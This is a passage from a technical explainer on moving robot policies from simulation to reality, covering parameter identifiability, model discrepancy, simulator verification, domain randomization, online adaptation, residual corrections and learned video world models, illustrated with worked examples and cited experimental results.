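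The block shows how such a trade-off arises. Suppose the table slopes upward by 1 degree in the direction of the push, and nobody has noticed. Gravity now helps friction to slow the block, and the deceleration is

$$a = g(\mu\cos\alpha + \sin\alpha),$$

where $\alpha$ is the slope. The simulated table is flat, so the fit attributes all of the deceleration to friction. The true coefficient is about 0.28, but the engineer still gets 0.30, and the simulator reproduces the recorded slide perfectly.

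The test at 2 metres per second does not reveal the mistake. The deceleration is the same at both speeds, so the real block stops after 0.68 metres, as the simulator predicts. The mistake shows only when the gripper pushes the block the other way. Released at 1 metre per second, the real block slides 0.19 metres, while the simulator still predicts 0.17. At 2 metres per second, the prediction is 0.09 metres short. The excess friction made up for the missing slope in the original direction, but both errors shorten the simulated slide when the block moves the other way.

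The usefulness of a held-out test therefore depends on which motions it includes. The wrong friction value would still fit new slides in the same direction, however many the engineer recorded. One slide in each direction is enough to separate friction from slope, because the average of the two decelerations depends on friction and their difference depends on the slope.

### Parameters that the data fix only in combination

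A parameter is *identifiable* if the measurements can determine its value. Slides in only one direction determine the combined effect of friction and slope, $\mu\cos\alpha + \sin\alpha$, but not each value separately. Any pair of values that gives the same total fits equally well. The block's mass is not identifiable at all from these slides because it cancels out of the equation.

An, Atkeson and Hollerbach (1986), in *Estimation of Inertial Parameters of Rigid Body Links of Manipulators*, worked this out for a robot arm with three rigid segments, or links. Each link has ten inertial parameters: its mass, three numbers that locate its centre of mass, and six that describe its resistance to turning. The thirty unknowns $\phi$ enter the equations of motion linearly:

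$$\tau = K\phi.$$

Here $\tau$ contains the joint torques, which the researchers calculated from the motor currents. They computed the matrix $K$ from the arm's geometry and recorded motion. For an equation of this form, *least squares* normally gives the best fit without a search: $\phi = (K^TK)^{-1}K^T\tau$.

The formula fails for this arm because $K^TK$ has no inverse. Eleven of the thirty parameters had no effect on the measured torques. Nine of these belonged to the first link, which could turn only about a vertical axis, so only its moment of inertia about that axis mattered. Ten more parameters affected the torques only through six combinations, and the remaining nine could each be determined separately, so the data could determine only fifteen numbers.

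The researchers avoided the problem by adding a small constant to the diagonal of $K^TK$. This method, *ridge regression*, makes the matrix invertible and favours small values among solutions that fit about equally well. From 600 measurements over three quick movements, it estimated the third link's mass at 1.9 kilograms, although the design drawings implied 19.7. The measurements and drawings agreed much better on the combinations, one of which came to 15.7 from the measurements and 12.8 from the drawings.

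The torques computed from the fitted parameters still matched the measured ones more closely than those computed from the drawings. An and colleagues point out that the missing parameters have no effect on controlling the arm, which is true as long as its base stays still. Read as real masses, the fitted values for the three links total less than 2 kilograms, compared with about 140 in the drawings. Using them to simulate the same arm on a moving cart would give badly wrong results.

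An engineer can detect this problem before recording any data. The matrix $K$ depends only on the arm's geometry and planned motion, so the engineer can calculate it in simulation. A standard technique, *singular value decomposition*, then shows which combinations of parameters the motion would reveal. The engineer can look for a motion that reveals more, as in SPI-Active, but some parameters stay hidden whatever the motion. *A Geometric Characterization of Observability in Inertial Parameter Identification* (2017) describes a line of research on which parameters, or combinations of them, unlimited data could identify.

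### When the equations leave something out

So far, some set of parameter values would have made the simulator correct, if only the slope had been among the parameters. Usually no such set exists, because the equations are incomplete. Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, proposed estimating the remaining error along with the parameters. They illustrated the method with a radiation release at Tomsk in Russia, but it applies to any simulator. The model is

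$$z_i = \eta(x_i, \theta) + \delta(x_i) + \varepsilon_i,$$

where $z_i$ is a measurement under conditions $x_i$, $\eta$ is the simulator's output and $\varepsilon_i$ is measurement noise. The new term $\delta$ is the *model discrepancy*, the error that remains at the best possible parameter values.

*UQ and Inverting Imperfect Models* (O'Hagan, 2016), a talk on uncertainty quantification, shows what happens when an analyst leaves $\delta$ out. In its example, a machine turns effort $x$ into work, and the simulator assumes the work is $\beta x$. This is correct at very low effort, with $\beta = 0.65$. At higher effort the real machine loses some work to friction, and its output is $0.65x/(1 + 0.05x)$. Here are the estimates of $\beta$, with standard deviations, from data over different ranges of effort.

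| Range of effort in the data | 91 observations | Unlimited observations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 2 | 0.611 ± 0.021 | 0.605 |
| 0.1 to 4 | 0.571 ± 0.012 | 0.565 |
| 2 to 6 | 0.528 ± 0.007 | 0.529 |

None of the estimates approaches 0.65. More data make them more precise but not more accurate, and in the last row the true value lies about 17 standard deviations from the estimate. The estimate also depends on which part of the curve the data cover, because a straight line that fits one part does not fit another. A robot engineer may therefore see the best-fit friction value change between slow and fast motions even though the surfaces are the same.

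The talk's second example, about prediction, is an object that warms up in a hot medium and then cools as the medium cools. O'Hagan fitted a slightly wrong formula to data from the early part of the warming. The fitted simulator predicted a peak temperature of 19.4 at time 5.0, but the real peak was 12.2 at time 2.2.

Bayesian calibration starts with a *prior*, a probability distribution for what the analyst believes before seeing the data, and updates it with the data to get a *posterior*. The usual prior for $\delta$ is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over smooth curves. Adding it to the simple machine makes the posterior for $\beta$ much wider, so the analyst is less confident in a wrong value. It also corrects predictions within the range of the data, and more observations improve these predictions. Far outside that range, the data contain no information about $\delta$,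 and the prediction depends on the simulator alone.

But the measurements still can't determine the true value of $\beta$, for the same reason as with the tilted table. For any value of $\theta$, some curve $\delta$ makes up the difference between the simulator and reality. In the block example, a friction of 0.30 with no discrepancy and a friction of 0.28 with a discrepancy of minus 1 centimetre both fit the recorded slide. *A Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling for High-Dimensional Computer Simulations* (2026) warns that the prior for the discrepancy can keep influencing the parameter estimates no matter how much data an analyst collects. Tuo and Wu (2017), in *Prediction based on the Kennedy-O'Hagan calibration model*, likewise describe the method as more dependable for predicting measurements than for finding parameters.

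Knowledge about the form of the error helps. For the simple machine, an analyst may know that the losses are zero at zero effort and increase with effort. Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014) recovered the true parameter only with a realistic prior of this kind. Engineers often have such knowledge about robots, for example that friction in a gearbox opposes the joint's rotation.

Yu and Liu (2026), in *Neural Fidelity Calibration for Informative Sim-to-Real Adaptation*, use a similar split for robots. They write the next state as the output of a calibrated simulator plus a residual plus noise. They also infer a distribution over parameter values rather than a single best-fitting set, which they argue overfits when the simulator is imperfect and real data are scarce. Their test robot had four wheels, one with a broken axle, and drove over snow, mud and wet grass. The inferred damping of the broken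 wheel averaged zero, as it should for a wheel that spins freely.

On this rough ground, the robot completed its course in 7 of 27 runs (26%) when its policy learned only from the real driving data, 14 of 27 (52%) with the calibrated simulator, and 19 of 27 (70%) with the residual as well. Calibration probably helped, but five more successes are weak evidence that the residual did. The simulated tests provide more support for the residual, since removing it lowered the score in all ten combinations of robot and terrain, though sometimes only slightly.

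### Checks that a written model allows

A good fit to the measurements can hide a programming error, just as it can hide a slope. An engineer who has the equations can look for such errors separately through verification, which doesn't require a real robot.

The simplest check is to run a case with a known exact solution. On a flat table with a friction coefficient of 0.30, a block released at 1 metre per second should stop after 170 millimetres. The semi-implicit Euler rule updates the velocity before the position, so the simulated block stops short by about 2 millimetres with steps of 4 milliseconds, 1 millimetre with steps of 2 milliseconds, and half a millimetre with steps of 1 millisecond.

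How these errors change with the step size is more informative than how large they are. As with the falling block earlier, halving the step should halve the error. If the error instead levels off at 3 millimetres, the program is solving a different equation. The cause may be a bug or a deliberate approximation, such as MuJoCo's soft contact. If it is an approximation, the remaining 3 millimetres is the error it introduces.

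Few robot motions have exact solutions, but an engineer can still check a simulation by shrinking the time step and seeing whether the result stops changing. If a grasp succeeds with a 4-millisecond step but fails with a 1-millisecond step, the success was probably a numerical artifact. Aljalbout and colleagues note that smaller steps or more accurate integration methods generally improve a simulation but take more computing time. The check works less well for motions that are very sensitive to their starting state, such as a cube tumbling, because tiny numerical differences can change which face the cube lands on.

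Conservation laws give further checks. A simulated pendulum without friction or a motor should keep its total energy, and any drift should shrink with the time step. With friction, the energy should still balance. A 100-gram block moving at 1 metre per second has 0.05 joules of kinetic energy, and friction should remove exactly that amount by the time the block stops. If two blocks collide with no outside force on them, their total momentum should be the same before and after, whatever contact model the engine uses. Their total kinetic energy may fall but should not rise.

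The can that PhysX threw out of a basket at 22 metres per second would fail the energy check immediately. The policy had only let go of it, but at that speed the can had as much kinetic energy as it would gain by falling 25 metres.

The flat-table simulator with a friction of 0.30 passes all of these checks because it solves its equations correctly. Its errors are the friction value and the missing slope. To find them without more slides, the engineer has to measure the slope and the friction independently. A spirit level would show the slope, since 1 degree raises one end of a metre-long table by 17 millimetres. Measuring friction is harder. A block on a tilting board should begin to slide at about 15.6 degrees if the coefficient is 0.28 and at 16.7 degrees if it is 0.30. To tell these apart, the engineer would have to read the angle to within half a degree, and friction is often higher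 on a resting block than on a sliding one.

A kitchen scale can measure the mass of the block, but weighing the links of a robot arm requires taking the arm apart. Armstrong (1986) published inertial parameters measured directly on a robot arm. At the time, according to An and colleagues, even manufacturers typically did not know these values accurately.

A measured value that disagrees with the fitted one suggests that the fit is compensating for another error. The Go2's missing 2.3 kilograms of payload are one example. Another is the acrylic cube in the earlier tossing experiment, which no engine simulated best using the measured friction. Replacing the fitted value with the measured one may make the predictions worse, because it removes the compensation but leaves the original error. With a friction of 0.28 and a flat table, the simulated block would slide 0.18 metres in both directions,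 and both distances would be wrong.

O'Hagan distinguishes physical parameters, whose true values matter, from tuning parameters, which only have to make the output fit. An engineer who will only push the block in the recorded direction can keep 0.30 as a tuning value for friction. To predict slides in both directions, the engineer has to add the slope to the simulator and fit the friction again.

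## Handling the error that calibration leaves

The engineer with the tilted table could repair the simulator by adding the slope. But often nobody knows what is missing, the missing effect takes too long to compute, or conditions change after calibration, for example when the robot picks up a load or walks onto mud. In these cases, engineers can train the policy to tolerate the remaining error, let it adapt on the robot, or learn a correction from real data and add it to the simulator. Aljalbout and colleagues recommend improving the simulator as far as possible before training the policy to cope with the rest.

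### Training across many simulated worlds

*Domain randomization* replaces the single calibrated value of each parameter with a range. Training then repeats three steps.

1. Draw a value for every randomized parameter, for example a friction coefficient between 0.2 and 0.4 and a motor delay between 0 and 50 milliseconds.
2. Run the policy for one episode in a simulator with those values.
3. Adjust the policy to raise its score, and start again with new values.

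Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, write the goal as

$$\pi_{\text{DR}} = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{M \sim \nu}\big[J_M(\pi)\big],$$

where $M$ is one simulated world, $\nu$ is the distribution that supplies the worlds, and $J_M(\pi)$ is the policy's expected score in $M$, here without a discount. The best policy is therefore the one with the highest average score over all the worlds.

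The policy does not receive the drawn values, so its performance depends heavily on whether it has memory. Suppose the gripper has to release the block so that it stops 17 centimetres away. Releasing it at 1 metre per second works if the friction coefficient is 0.3, but the block slides 25 centimetres if the coefficient is 0.2 and only 13 if it is 0.4. A policy without memory has to pick one speed for all of these coefficients, while a policy with memory can give the block a short test push and choose the next speed based on how far it slides.

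Someone still has to choose the ranges. If they are too narrow, they may exclude the real robot, and if they are too wide, the policy may never learn the task. Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues at OpenAI automated the choice in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019). Their method, *automatic domain randomization*, starts each physical range as a single value taken from calibration, then adjusts the ranges as follows.

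1. Pick a parameter at random, and pick the lower or upper end of its range.
2. Fix the parameter at that end, draw the others from their ranges, and run the policy.
3. Add the policy's score, the number of goals it reached in the episode, to a list for that end.
4. When the list is long enough, take the average and clear the list. If the average is above an upper threshold, move that end outwards by a fixed step. If it is below a lower threshold, move it inwards.

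In between, the program runs ordinary training episodes, drawing every parameter from its range. The simulated worlds become more varied only as fast as the policy learns to handle them.

The OpenAI team used this method to train a five-fingered robot hand to solve a Rubik's cube. Standard software computed the sequence of turns, and the policy had to carry them out without dropping the cube. Training took several months on 64 graphics processors and 920 machines with 32 processor cores each, and produced roughly 13,000 years of simulated experience. The policy then solved the cube on the real hand without training on real data.

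Besides using randomization, the team improved the simulator itself. In their earlier version, the two outer joints of each finger moved about the same distance, whereas on the real hand the inner of the two bends first. They added a simulated tendon and pulleys to reproduce this, recalibrated the hand, and report that performance improved significantly. They calibrated the cube only roughly, because they needed just a plausible starting point for the randomization ranges. They also varied motor delays and play in the gears, which they had to model themselves, and used random neural networks to create disturbances that stood in for other effects missing from the simulator.

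### What the theory assumes and shows

Chen and colleagues ask how much a policy loses by training only in randomized simulation. They compare its score in the real environment with the best possible policy's score there. This loss differs from the performance gap, which compares one policy's simulated and real scores.

The analysis assumes that one of the simulated worlds matches reality exactly, that training finds the policy with the best average score, and that the robot can get from any state to any other in at most $D$ steps on average. A block that falls off the table and out of reach breaks the last assumption. Without that assumption, the loss can grow in proportion to the length of the run, $H$, which is the worst possible rate.

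For a finite number of worlds $N$, they prove that

$$\text{loss} = O\!\left(D\sqrt{N^3 H \log(NH)}\right).$$

The total loss grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps, $H$, so the average loss per step shrinks as the run gets longer. If every pair of worlds differs clearly in the outcome of at least one action, the total loss grows only as a power of $\log H$.

The main step of the proof compares the randomized policy with one that first experiments to find out which world it is in and then acts on what it has found. Suppose this second policy loses at most $C$ in any world. The randomized policy has the best average score, so its average loss is also at most $C$, and its losses in the $N$ worlds total at most $NC$. No loss can be negative, so its loss in the real world is also at most $NC$. The second policy needs memory to do its experiments, so the result holds only for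 policies with memory.

Friction can take infinitely many values, so the chance that a random draw lands close to the real world replaces $1/N$, and the bound on the loss holds only if similar worlds give the policy similar scores. Doubling the width of one range halves that chance and doubles the bound. Doubling ten ranges multiplies the bound by 1,024. The loss itself may not grow, but the larger bound is a reason not to make the ranges wider than necessary.

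The theorem's bound is much too loose to certify a particular robot. With 100 worlds, $D$ set to 10 steps and the unstated constant set to 1, the bound falls below the worst possible loss only after about 2.6 billion steps, or about four years of continuous operation at 20 commands per second. The theorem is more useful for explaining why variation and memory help.

The assumption that reality is among the simulated worlds can also fail when the parameter range seems wide enough. On the table with the unnoticed 1-degree slope, a friction value of 0.30 reproduces the uphill slide and 0.27 reproduces the downhill one. Both values are within a training range of 0.2 to 0.4, but each training episode uses a single value for both directions, so no episode reproduces both slides. A policy that estimates friction from an uphill push will then send the block about two centimetres too far downhill.

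With randomization, an engineer therefore has to check that the real friction value lies inside the sampled range, rather than that a single calibrated value is right. This is easier for a quantity that someone can measure roughly. To check for effects that nobody has listed, the engineer can replay real recordings in the simulator under many sampled parameter settings and look for one setting that reproduces all of them. If there is none, the equations are probably missing something, and wider ranges may not help.

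### The cost of tolerance

A policy that has to work in every sampled world may learn a strategy that is mediocre in all of them. With the block, the safe strategy is to keep hold of it and push it slowly all the way to the target. This works at any friction but takes longer than a well-judged release.

In *World Translation*, Yao, Chang and Chen (2026) measured this drawback on a real Unitree Go2, the four-legged robot from the calibration experiments, with a ball rolling freely in a box on its back. They started with one policy trained without randomization and trained it further with either randomized physics or a learned correction. All versions received the same sequence of turning commands.

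| Further training | Error in turning speed (rad/s) | Variation in pitch and roll (rad) | Power (W) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.248 | 0.052 | 28.1 |
| Domain randomization | 0.331 | 0.069 | 22.0 |
| World Translation | 0.179 | 0.051 | 29.6 |

The randomized policy used the least power but followed the commands worst, worse even than the policy with no further training. Yao and colleagues attribute this to excessive caution. Another possible reason is that their randomization ranges did not include the real conditions. They added at most 3 kilograms to the robot's body, whereas the ball in the simulated version of the task weighed 5 kilograms and, unlike a fixed extra mass, could roll around. The table also gives no spread over repeated runs.

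Sobanbabu and colleagues found in calibration experiments on the same type of robot that wider ranges also made jumping worse but helped the robot follow a body tilt.

### Adapting while the robot runs

A robot can avoid some of this caution by working out its current conditions as it moves. *RMA* (Kumar, Fu and colleagues, 2021) does this with two networks, a base policy and an adaptation module, both trained entirely in simulation.

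In the first stage, the simulator supplies the true conditions, such as friction and payload. An encoder compresses them into a short list of numbers $z_t$, and the base policy learns to walk using $z_t$ and its usual observations. Because $z_t$ isn't available on the real robot, the adaptation module learns in the second stage to estimate it from recent motion and commands, by minimizing $\|\hat z_t - z_t\|^2$. On the robot, the base policy uses the estimate $\hat z_t$, which the module keeps updating.

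This resembles calibration, except that it happens continuously and produces no values that an engineer could read as a mass or a friction coefficient. It also avoids part of the identifiability problem, because the policy can work from the combined effect of friction and slope, at least until the robot pushes in the opposite direction. Kumar and colleagues ran one policy on the A1, a small four-legged robot, over rocks, sand, stairs, tall vegetation and slippery ground, without calibrating the simulator or training the policy further on the robot.

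Recent motion does not always contain the information a robot needs to adapt. Yao and colleagues give the example of a foot hitting an obstacle, which the robot's earlier joint readings could not have predicted. Adaptation can help only after the contact has begun to affect the robot.

Yu and Liu adapt the simulator as well as the policy during a run. Their system, which drove the robot with the broken axle over snow and mud, compares the latest two seconds of motion with a reference recording. If the two differ too much, it does the following:

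1. It infers a probability distribution over the physical parameters and over the remaining errors in the motion and the terrain map.
2. It draws samples from this distribution and starts a parallel simulation with each.
3. It trains the policy further in those simulations, which takes 0.2 seconds per round, and returns it to the robot.

In effect, this is domain randomization with ranges that come from the robot's recent motion. If the distribution is very wide, the samples include worlds so slippery or sticky that the policy earns almost no reward in the short time available. A separate network therefore learns how far to pull each sample towards the mean.

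In simulated tests, the detector caught 97% of abnormal two-second windows on flat ground and 80% on rough ground, with false alarm rates of 1% and 7%. Yu and Liu note that slow changes produce little signal, so gradual wear could go unnoticed during a run. The policy also keeps its new training when the ground returns to normal, and may not recover its earlier behaviour.

Adaptation makes testing harder because the robot's behaviour depends on what has just happened to it. A success rate measured with a constant payload is a poor guide to how the robot will behave when the payload falls off. A useful test changes the conditions partway through a run and measures how long the robot takes to recover. In simulation, the engineer can also compare the module's estimate with the true $z_t$. With Yu and Liu's method, the policy itself changes during the run, so by the end the robot is using a different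 policy from the one that was scored beforehand.

### Learning a correction to the engine

Randomization and adaptation, as Kumar and colleagues use them, leave the physics engine as it is. A *residual model* changes it by adding a learned correction. The simplest version corrects the output:

$$s_{t+1} = f_{\text{sim}}(s_t, a_t) + g(s_t, a_t).$$

To train $g$, an engineer sets the simulator to a recorded state, applies the recorded action, and subtracts the simulated next state from the real one. These differences are the training data. Aljalbout and colleagues list examples that correct for air flow around fast drones, friction and flexing that the engine leaves out, and the bending of a soft pneumatic arm.

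In 2023, Kaufmann and colleagues used residuals to train a racing drone that beat human champions. *Adapting World Models with Latent-State Dynamics Residuals* (Lanier, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that Kaufmann's team corrected its simulator with two standard statistical methods, Gaussian processes and k-nearest-neighbour regression. The nearest-neighbour method averages the errors from the few recorded situations most similar to the current one, so an engineer can trace any of its corrections back to the flights that produced it.

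Another option is to correct the actions before they reach the engine. *ASAP* (2025) does this for a humanoid robot, with

$$s_{t+1} = f_{\text{sim}}(s_t, a_t + \Delta a_t).$$

A network learns the correction $\Delta a_t$ by trial and error while the simulator replays real runs. Training rewards the network when the simulated body matches the recorded positions, rotations and speeds, and penalizes large corrections. The walking or jumping policy then trains further in the corrected simulator.

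An output correction can place the block slightly inside the table, leaving the engine to handle an overlap that its own rules would not have produced. With an action correction, the engine still computes every motion, so contacts and joint limits stay consistent. But no motor command can affect the block after the gripper lets go. If the real friction coefficient is 0.2 and the simulated one is 0.3, the network can make the block stop in the right place only by releasing it at 1.22 metres per second instead of 1, so its speed along the way is wrong.

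A more targeted approach replaces only the part of the simulator known to be poor. In *Learning agile and dynamic motor skills for legged robots*, Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019) kept a conventional rigid-body simulation of ANYmal, a four-legged robot, but considered its actuators almost impossible to model accurately by hand. They recorded data from the real actuators and trained an *actuator network* to predict the torque that follows a command. They used this network for all 12 joints in the simulation where they trained the walking policies. With one of these policies, the robot ran 25% faster than its previous record.

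The actuator network does the same job as the $\tanh$ formula from the Go2 calibration, but uses a learned function instead of one fitted constant. It is easier to check than a correction to the whole state because an engineer can clamp a single joint to a test bench, send it commands, and compare the predicted torque with the measured one. The masses and friction values in the rest of the simulator still need to be calibrated.

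### When the state is an image or partly hidden

These corrections need a compact list of positions and speeds. Lanier and colleagues extend the idea to camera images by first training a network on simulated experience to compress each image and predict the next compressed state. They freeze this network and train a small one to correct its predictions:

$$P_{\text{real}} = \text{softmax}(u + e).$$

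Here $u$ contains the frozen network's scores for the possible next states, $e$ is the correction, and the softmax function turns the sum into probabilities.

The researchers tested the method on a small wheeled robot that had to stay in its lane, using about 17 minutes of human driving as real data. Four trained copies of each policy made five attempts. The robot got round the track without the correction but strayed far from the centre of the lane, whereas it stayed close to the centre with the correction. When the researchers reversed the effect of every command, only the corrected model produced a policy that completed laps.

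The correction seems to work because it is small. In simulated tests with altered physics and 40,000 recorded steps, retraining larger parts of the model eventually led to overfitting, while the correction kept its performance through 3 million updates. With only 10,000 steps, the correction could overfit too. Lanier and colleagues suspect that so little data is enough only for conceptually simple changes. Reversing the commands is drastic but still conceptually simple, because the change is very regular.

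World Translation, which did best in the rolling-ball test, addresses causes that the robot's sensors miss. The simulator first computes a step, for example one in which the ball hits the side of the box. One network extracts a description of what happened from the result, a second translates that description into its real-world equivalent, and a third computes the observation the real robot would have received. Yao and colleagues trained these networks on simulated data and 20 minutes of real walking, and did not need to match individual real and simulated steps.

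For a more controlled test, they used a second simulation with different parameters in place of reality. With the ball on the Go2's back, the translated simulation's error after one step was 0.148, compared with 0.298 for a learned model that relied on a memory of past observations. In longer runs, the translated simulation stayed stable for 30 steps, and about 2% of runs had diverged after 50. An ordinary output correction diverged quickly, partly because it could put the robot into physically impossible contacts. The uncorrected simulator never diverged, so a correction can improve each step and still make a long simulation worse.

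World Translation cannot add an effect that the engine lacks entirely. If the simulated robot carries no ball, there is no collision to translate. Yao and colleagues also acknowledge that they can judge the translation only indirectly, for example by the accuracy of its predictions, and that some failures may go unnoticed.

### Checking a correction

A residual is the first part of the simulator with no physical meaning. An engineer can check the block's mass by weighing it, but a network's internal numbers don't correspond to anything she could measure. Yu and Liu note that the real robot provides no true value to compare their residual with, so they judged it by whether the policy improved.

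The engineer can still measure how large the correction is under different conditions. Suppose the simulator models the table as flat, with a friction coefficient of 0.30 fitted to uphill slides. A residual trained on slides in both directions will be close to zero uphill and reduce the deceleration by about 0.34 metres per second squared downhill. A correction that depends on direction suggests a slope, which the engineer can then add to the equations. With dozens of inputs, such patterns are much harder to spot.

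The program can also limit the size of the residual. At a friction of 0.30, the simulated block decelerates at 2.94 metres per second squared. If the residual can change this by at most 1, a block released at 1 metre per second will stop after 13 to 26 centimetres, whatever the network outputs, and can never speed up on its own. The limit has to be large enough to correct the real error, and here it is just large enough for a true friction of 0.2. The penalty in *ASAP* is weaker protection, because it discourages large corrections without ruling them out. Yu and Liu bound both the parameters and the residuals, so their system cannot, for example, infer that more than two of the four wheels are broken.

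Such limits work because the correction has physical units and the physics engine gives a reasonable answer without it. In Lanier and colleagues' model, the correction acts on scores for compressed states, and the network it corrects is itself learned. An engineer can cap those scores too, but cannot tell from the cap whether the robot's predicted position might be wrong by a millimetre or a metre.

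## How a simulator learns dynamics from data

A learned simulator replaces the physics engine instead of correcting it, as a residual model does. Replacing the engine is most attractive where the equations are hard to write or solve, as with the flung cloth that three physics engines simulated badly in the motion-capture tests. Yin, Mei and colleagues (2026) suggest in *PlayWorld* that a video model could simulate cloth and liquids without a hand-built model. A video model can also start from a photograph of the real scene, and its output looks like the images from the robot's cameras. The experiments below include cloth, rope and piles of small objects, but no liquids.

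### One training example

Suppose a camera has recorded the gripper pushing the wooden block. One training example consists of a few successive frames, the command $a_t$ that the robot received at the last of them, and the frame that followed. Many learned simulators process it like this:

1. An *encoder* network $E$ compresses each frame $x_t$ into a shorter list of numbers, $z_t = E(x_t)$, called a *latent*. Even a small colour image of 128 by 128 pixels contains 49,152 numbers, most of them irrelevant to the motion.
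2. A *dynamics* network $F$ takes the recent latents and the command and predicts the next latent, $\hat z_{t+1} = F(z_{t-H:t}, a_t)$.
3. The program encodes the frame that really followed and computes the error, for example $L = \|\hat z_{t+1} - z_{t+1}\|^2$.
4. It calculates how $L$ would change with each of the network's weights $\theta$, and moves them all slightly in the direction that reduces it: $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\, \partial L/\partial\theta$, where $\eta$ sets the size of the move.

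The program repeats this over many thousands of examples. A *decoder* network turns latents back into images.

A toy model with a single weight shows how this differs from calibration. It predicts that the block sliding at speed $v$ will have speed $v' = wv$ a twentieth of a second later. With a friction coefficient of 0.30, the real block slows from 1 metre per second to 0.853 in that time. If $w$ starts at 1, the error is 0.147 and the slope of the squared error is 0.294, so one step with $\eta = 0.1$ moves the weight to 0.971. After enough steps, the weight settles at 0.853 and the model reproduces the recording exactly.

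But $w$ differs from a friction coefficient because the toy model removes the same fraction of speed in every step, while friction removes the same amount. When the block starts at 2 metres per second, the model predicts that it slows to 1.71, but the real block slows only to 1.85. A network with millions of weights could fit both speeds if both were in the recordings, but its training would still not determine its prediction for 4 metres per second.

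In use, the model has no recording to compare its predictions with. The predicted latent $\hat z_{t+1}$ goes back into the dynamics network with the next command to produce $\hat z_{t+2}$, and so on, so an early error can affect every later prediction. The model also needs some memory, because one image may not show the whole state. If the gripper hides the block, only earlier frames show where it was. The survey *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes this as inferring a belief-like state from the history of observations and actions.

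### Compact latents for planning

A simulator that only has to help a policy choose actions does not need to draw every frame. The best-known models of this kind belong to the Dreamer line. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, describe its third version, whose core is

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}), \qquad z_t \sim q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t), \qquad \hat z_t \sim p(\hat z_t \mid h_t).$$

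The memory $h_t$ summarises everything up to the present moment. The encoder $q$ combines it with the new image to produce the latent $z_t$, and the predictor $p$ has to guess that latent without the image. Both give probability distributions, since the same push may have more than one outcome. The model trains on the loss

$$L = L_{\text{pred}} + \max\big(1, \text{KL}[\text{sg}(q)\,\|\,p]\big) + 0.1\,\max\big(1, \text{KL}[q\,\|\,\text{sg}(p)]\big).$$

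KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two distributions are, and sg marks a distribution that the program treats as fixed. The middle term therefore pulls the prediction towards the encoder's latent. The last term, with a tenth of the weight, makes the latents easier to predict.

The model could minimize these two terms alone by giving every image the same latent, which would make prediction trivial but the latent useless. $L_{\text{pred}}$ discourages this by requiring the model to use $h_t$ and $z_t$ to reconstruct the image and predict the reward and whether the episode continues. The floor of 1 stops each KL term from affecting training once it falls below 1, so that training can concentrate on the reconstruction.

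The policy then learns from predicted rollouts. Each rollout starts from a recorded situation and runs for 16 steps entirely in latents, with $\hat z_t$ in place of $z_t$. Another network estimates the rewards beyond those steps. Hafner and colleagues' algorithm beat specialised algorithms across more than 150 tasks with one fixed configuration, and was the first to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch without human data. The tasks were games and simulated control problems, so these results do not show how well the method works on a real robot.

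### Predicting video

Many robot policies take camera images as input, so a simulator used to test them has to produce such images. A network trained to minimise squared pixel error produces poor images when several outcomes are possible. If a block balanced on an edge may fall left or right, the prediction with the lowest average error is a faint block on each side.

*Diffusion models* avoid this by generating one possible outcome at a time. In training, the program adds random noise $\epsilon$ to the recorded future frames, and the network has to work out what was added:

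$$L = \mathbb{E}\big[\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x^{(n)}, n, c)\|^2\big].$$

Here $x^{(n)}$ is the video at noise level $n$, and the context $c$ contains the earlier frames and the robot's actions. To generate a video, the model starts from pure noise and removes it in steps, guided by the context. Different starting noise can give different outcomes, and each should be sharp.

Engineers usually build such a network by taking a model that already generates general video and training it further on robot recordings. Yin and colleagues started from Stable Video Diffusion, added an action for each frame, and had the model predict three camera views together.

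A general video model has no input for joint commands, so someone has to add one. *OSCAR* (2026) distinguishes two methods. One feeds the network a compact code for the action or the gripper's pose, and the network has to learn where that places the arm in the image. The other draws the commanded motion in image space as a guide to where the arm should appear, so the network mainly has to predict how the arm affects the objects.

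Some video models generate a whole clip at once. *Autoregressive* models generate a frame or a short group of frames at a time, using the frames they have already generated as input. A simulator that reacts to a policy has to be autoregressive, because the policy needs the latest image to choose its next action. Many diffusion models are too slow for this, since each frame takes several rounds of noise removal.

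### Interactive World Simulator

In *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*, Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026) built a small, fast model of this kind for ALOHA, a two-armed robot. They recorded about 600 episodes of free play for each of six tasks, including pushing a T-shaped block, threading a rope through clips and sweeping up a pile of pieces. Recording each task took one person about six hours and produced a little over three hours of motion, at 200 steps an episode and ten steps a second.

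They trained the model in two stages. The first produces the encoder and decoder. Each image gets the same noise at two strengths, $\sigma_t > \sigma_s$, and the decoder $D$ learns to turn the noisier version into the cleaner one with the help of the latent:

$$\hat x_{\sigma_s} = D(x_{\sigma_t};\, \sigma_t, \sigma_s, z), \qquad L = w(\sigma_t)\,\|\hat x_{\sigma_s} - x_{\sigma_s}\|^2,$$

where $w$ balances the noise levels. A network trained like this is a *consistency model*. It can jump across a large range of noise at once, so it needs only a few steps to make an image.

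The second stage freezes both networks and trains the dynamics. The model receives past latents, the actions and a next latent obscured by noise, and learns to remove that noise. The researchers also add a little noise to the past latents to prepare the model for use, when those latents will be its own slightly wrong predictions.

Training took about 18 hours on one H200, a data-centre graphics processor. The model then ran on a single RTX 4090, a consumer card, for more than ten minutes without the picture breaking down. It produced 15 frames a second, about one and a half times real speed, which is fast enough for a person to steer, though physics engines can simulate thousands of robots at once. The model was compared with real recordings only over 19-second runs, so the ten-minute runs are evidence that it stays stable, but not that it stays accurate.

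To find out whether the simulator could replace the robot as a source of training data, people steered the simulated arms through 100 demonstrations of each task. The researchers trained policies on these, trained others on 100 real demonstrations, and ran each policy ten times per task on the real robot. The scores give partial credit, for example for grasping a mug without placing it on the plate. The averages were as follows:

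| Policy | Simulator data only | Real data only |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Policy | 87.9% | 90.3% |
| ACT | 76.2% | 73.6% |
| π0.5 | 73.1% | 88.8% |

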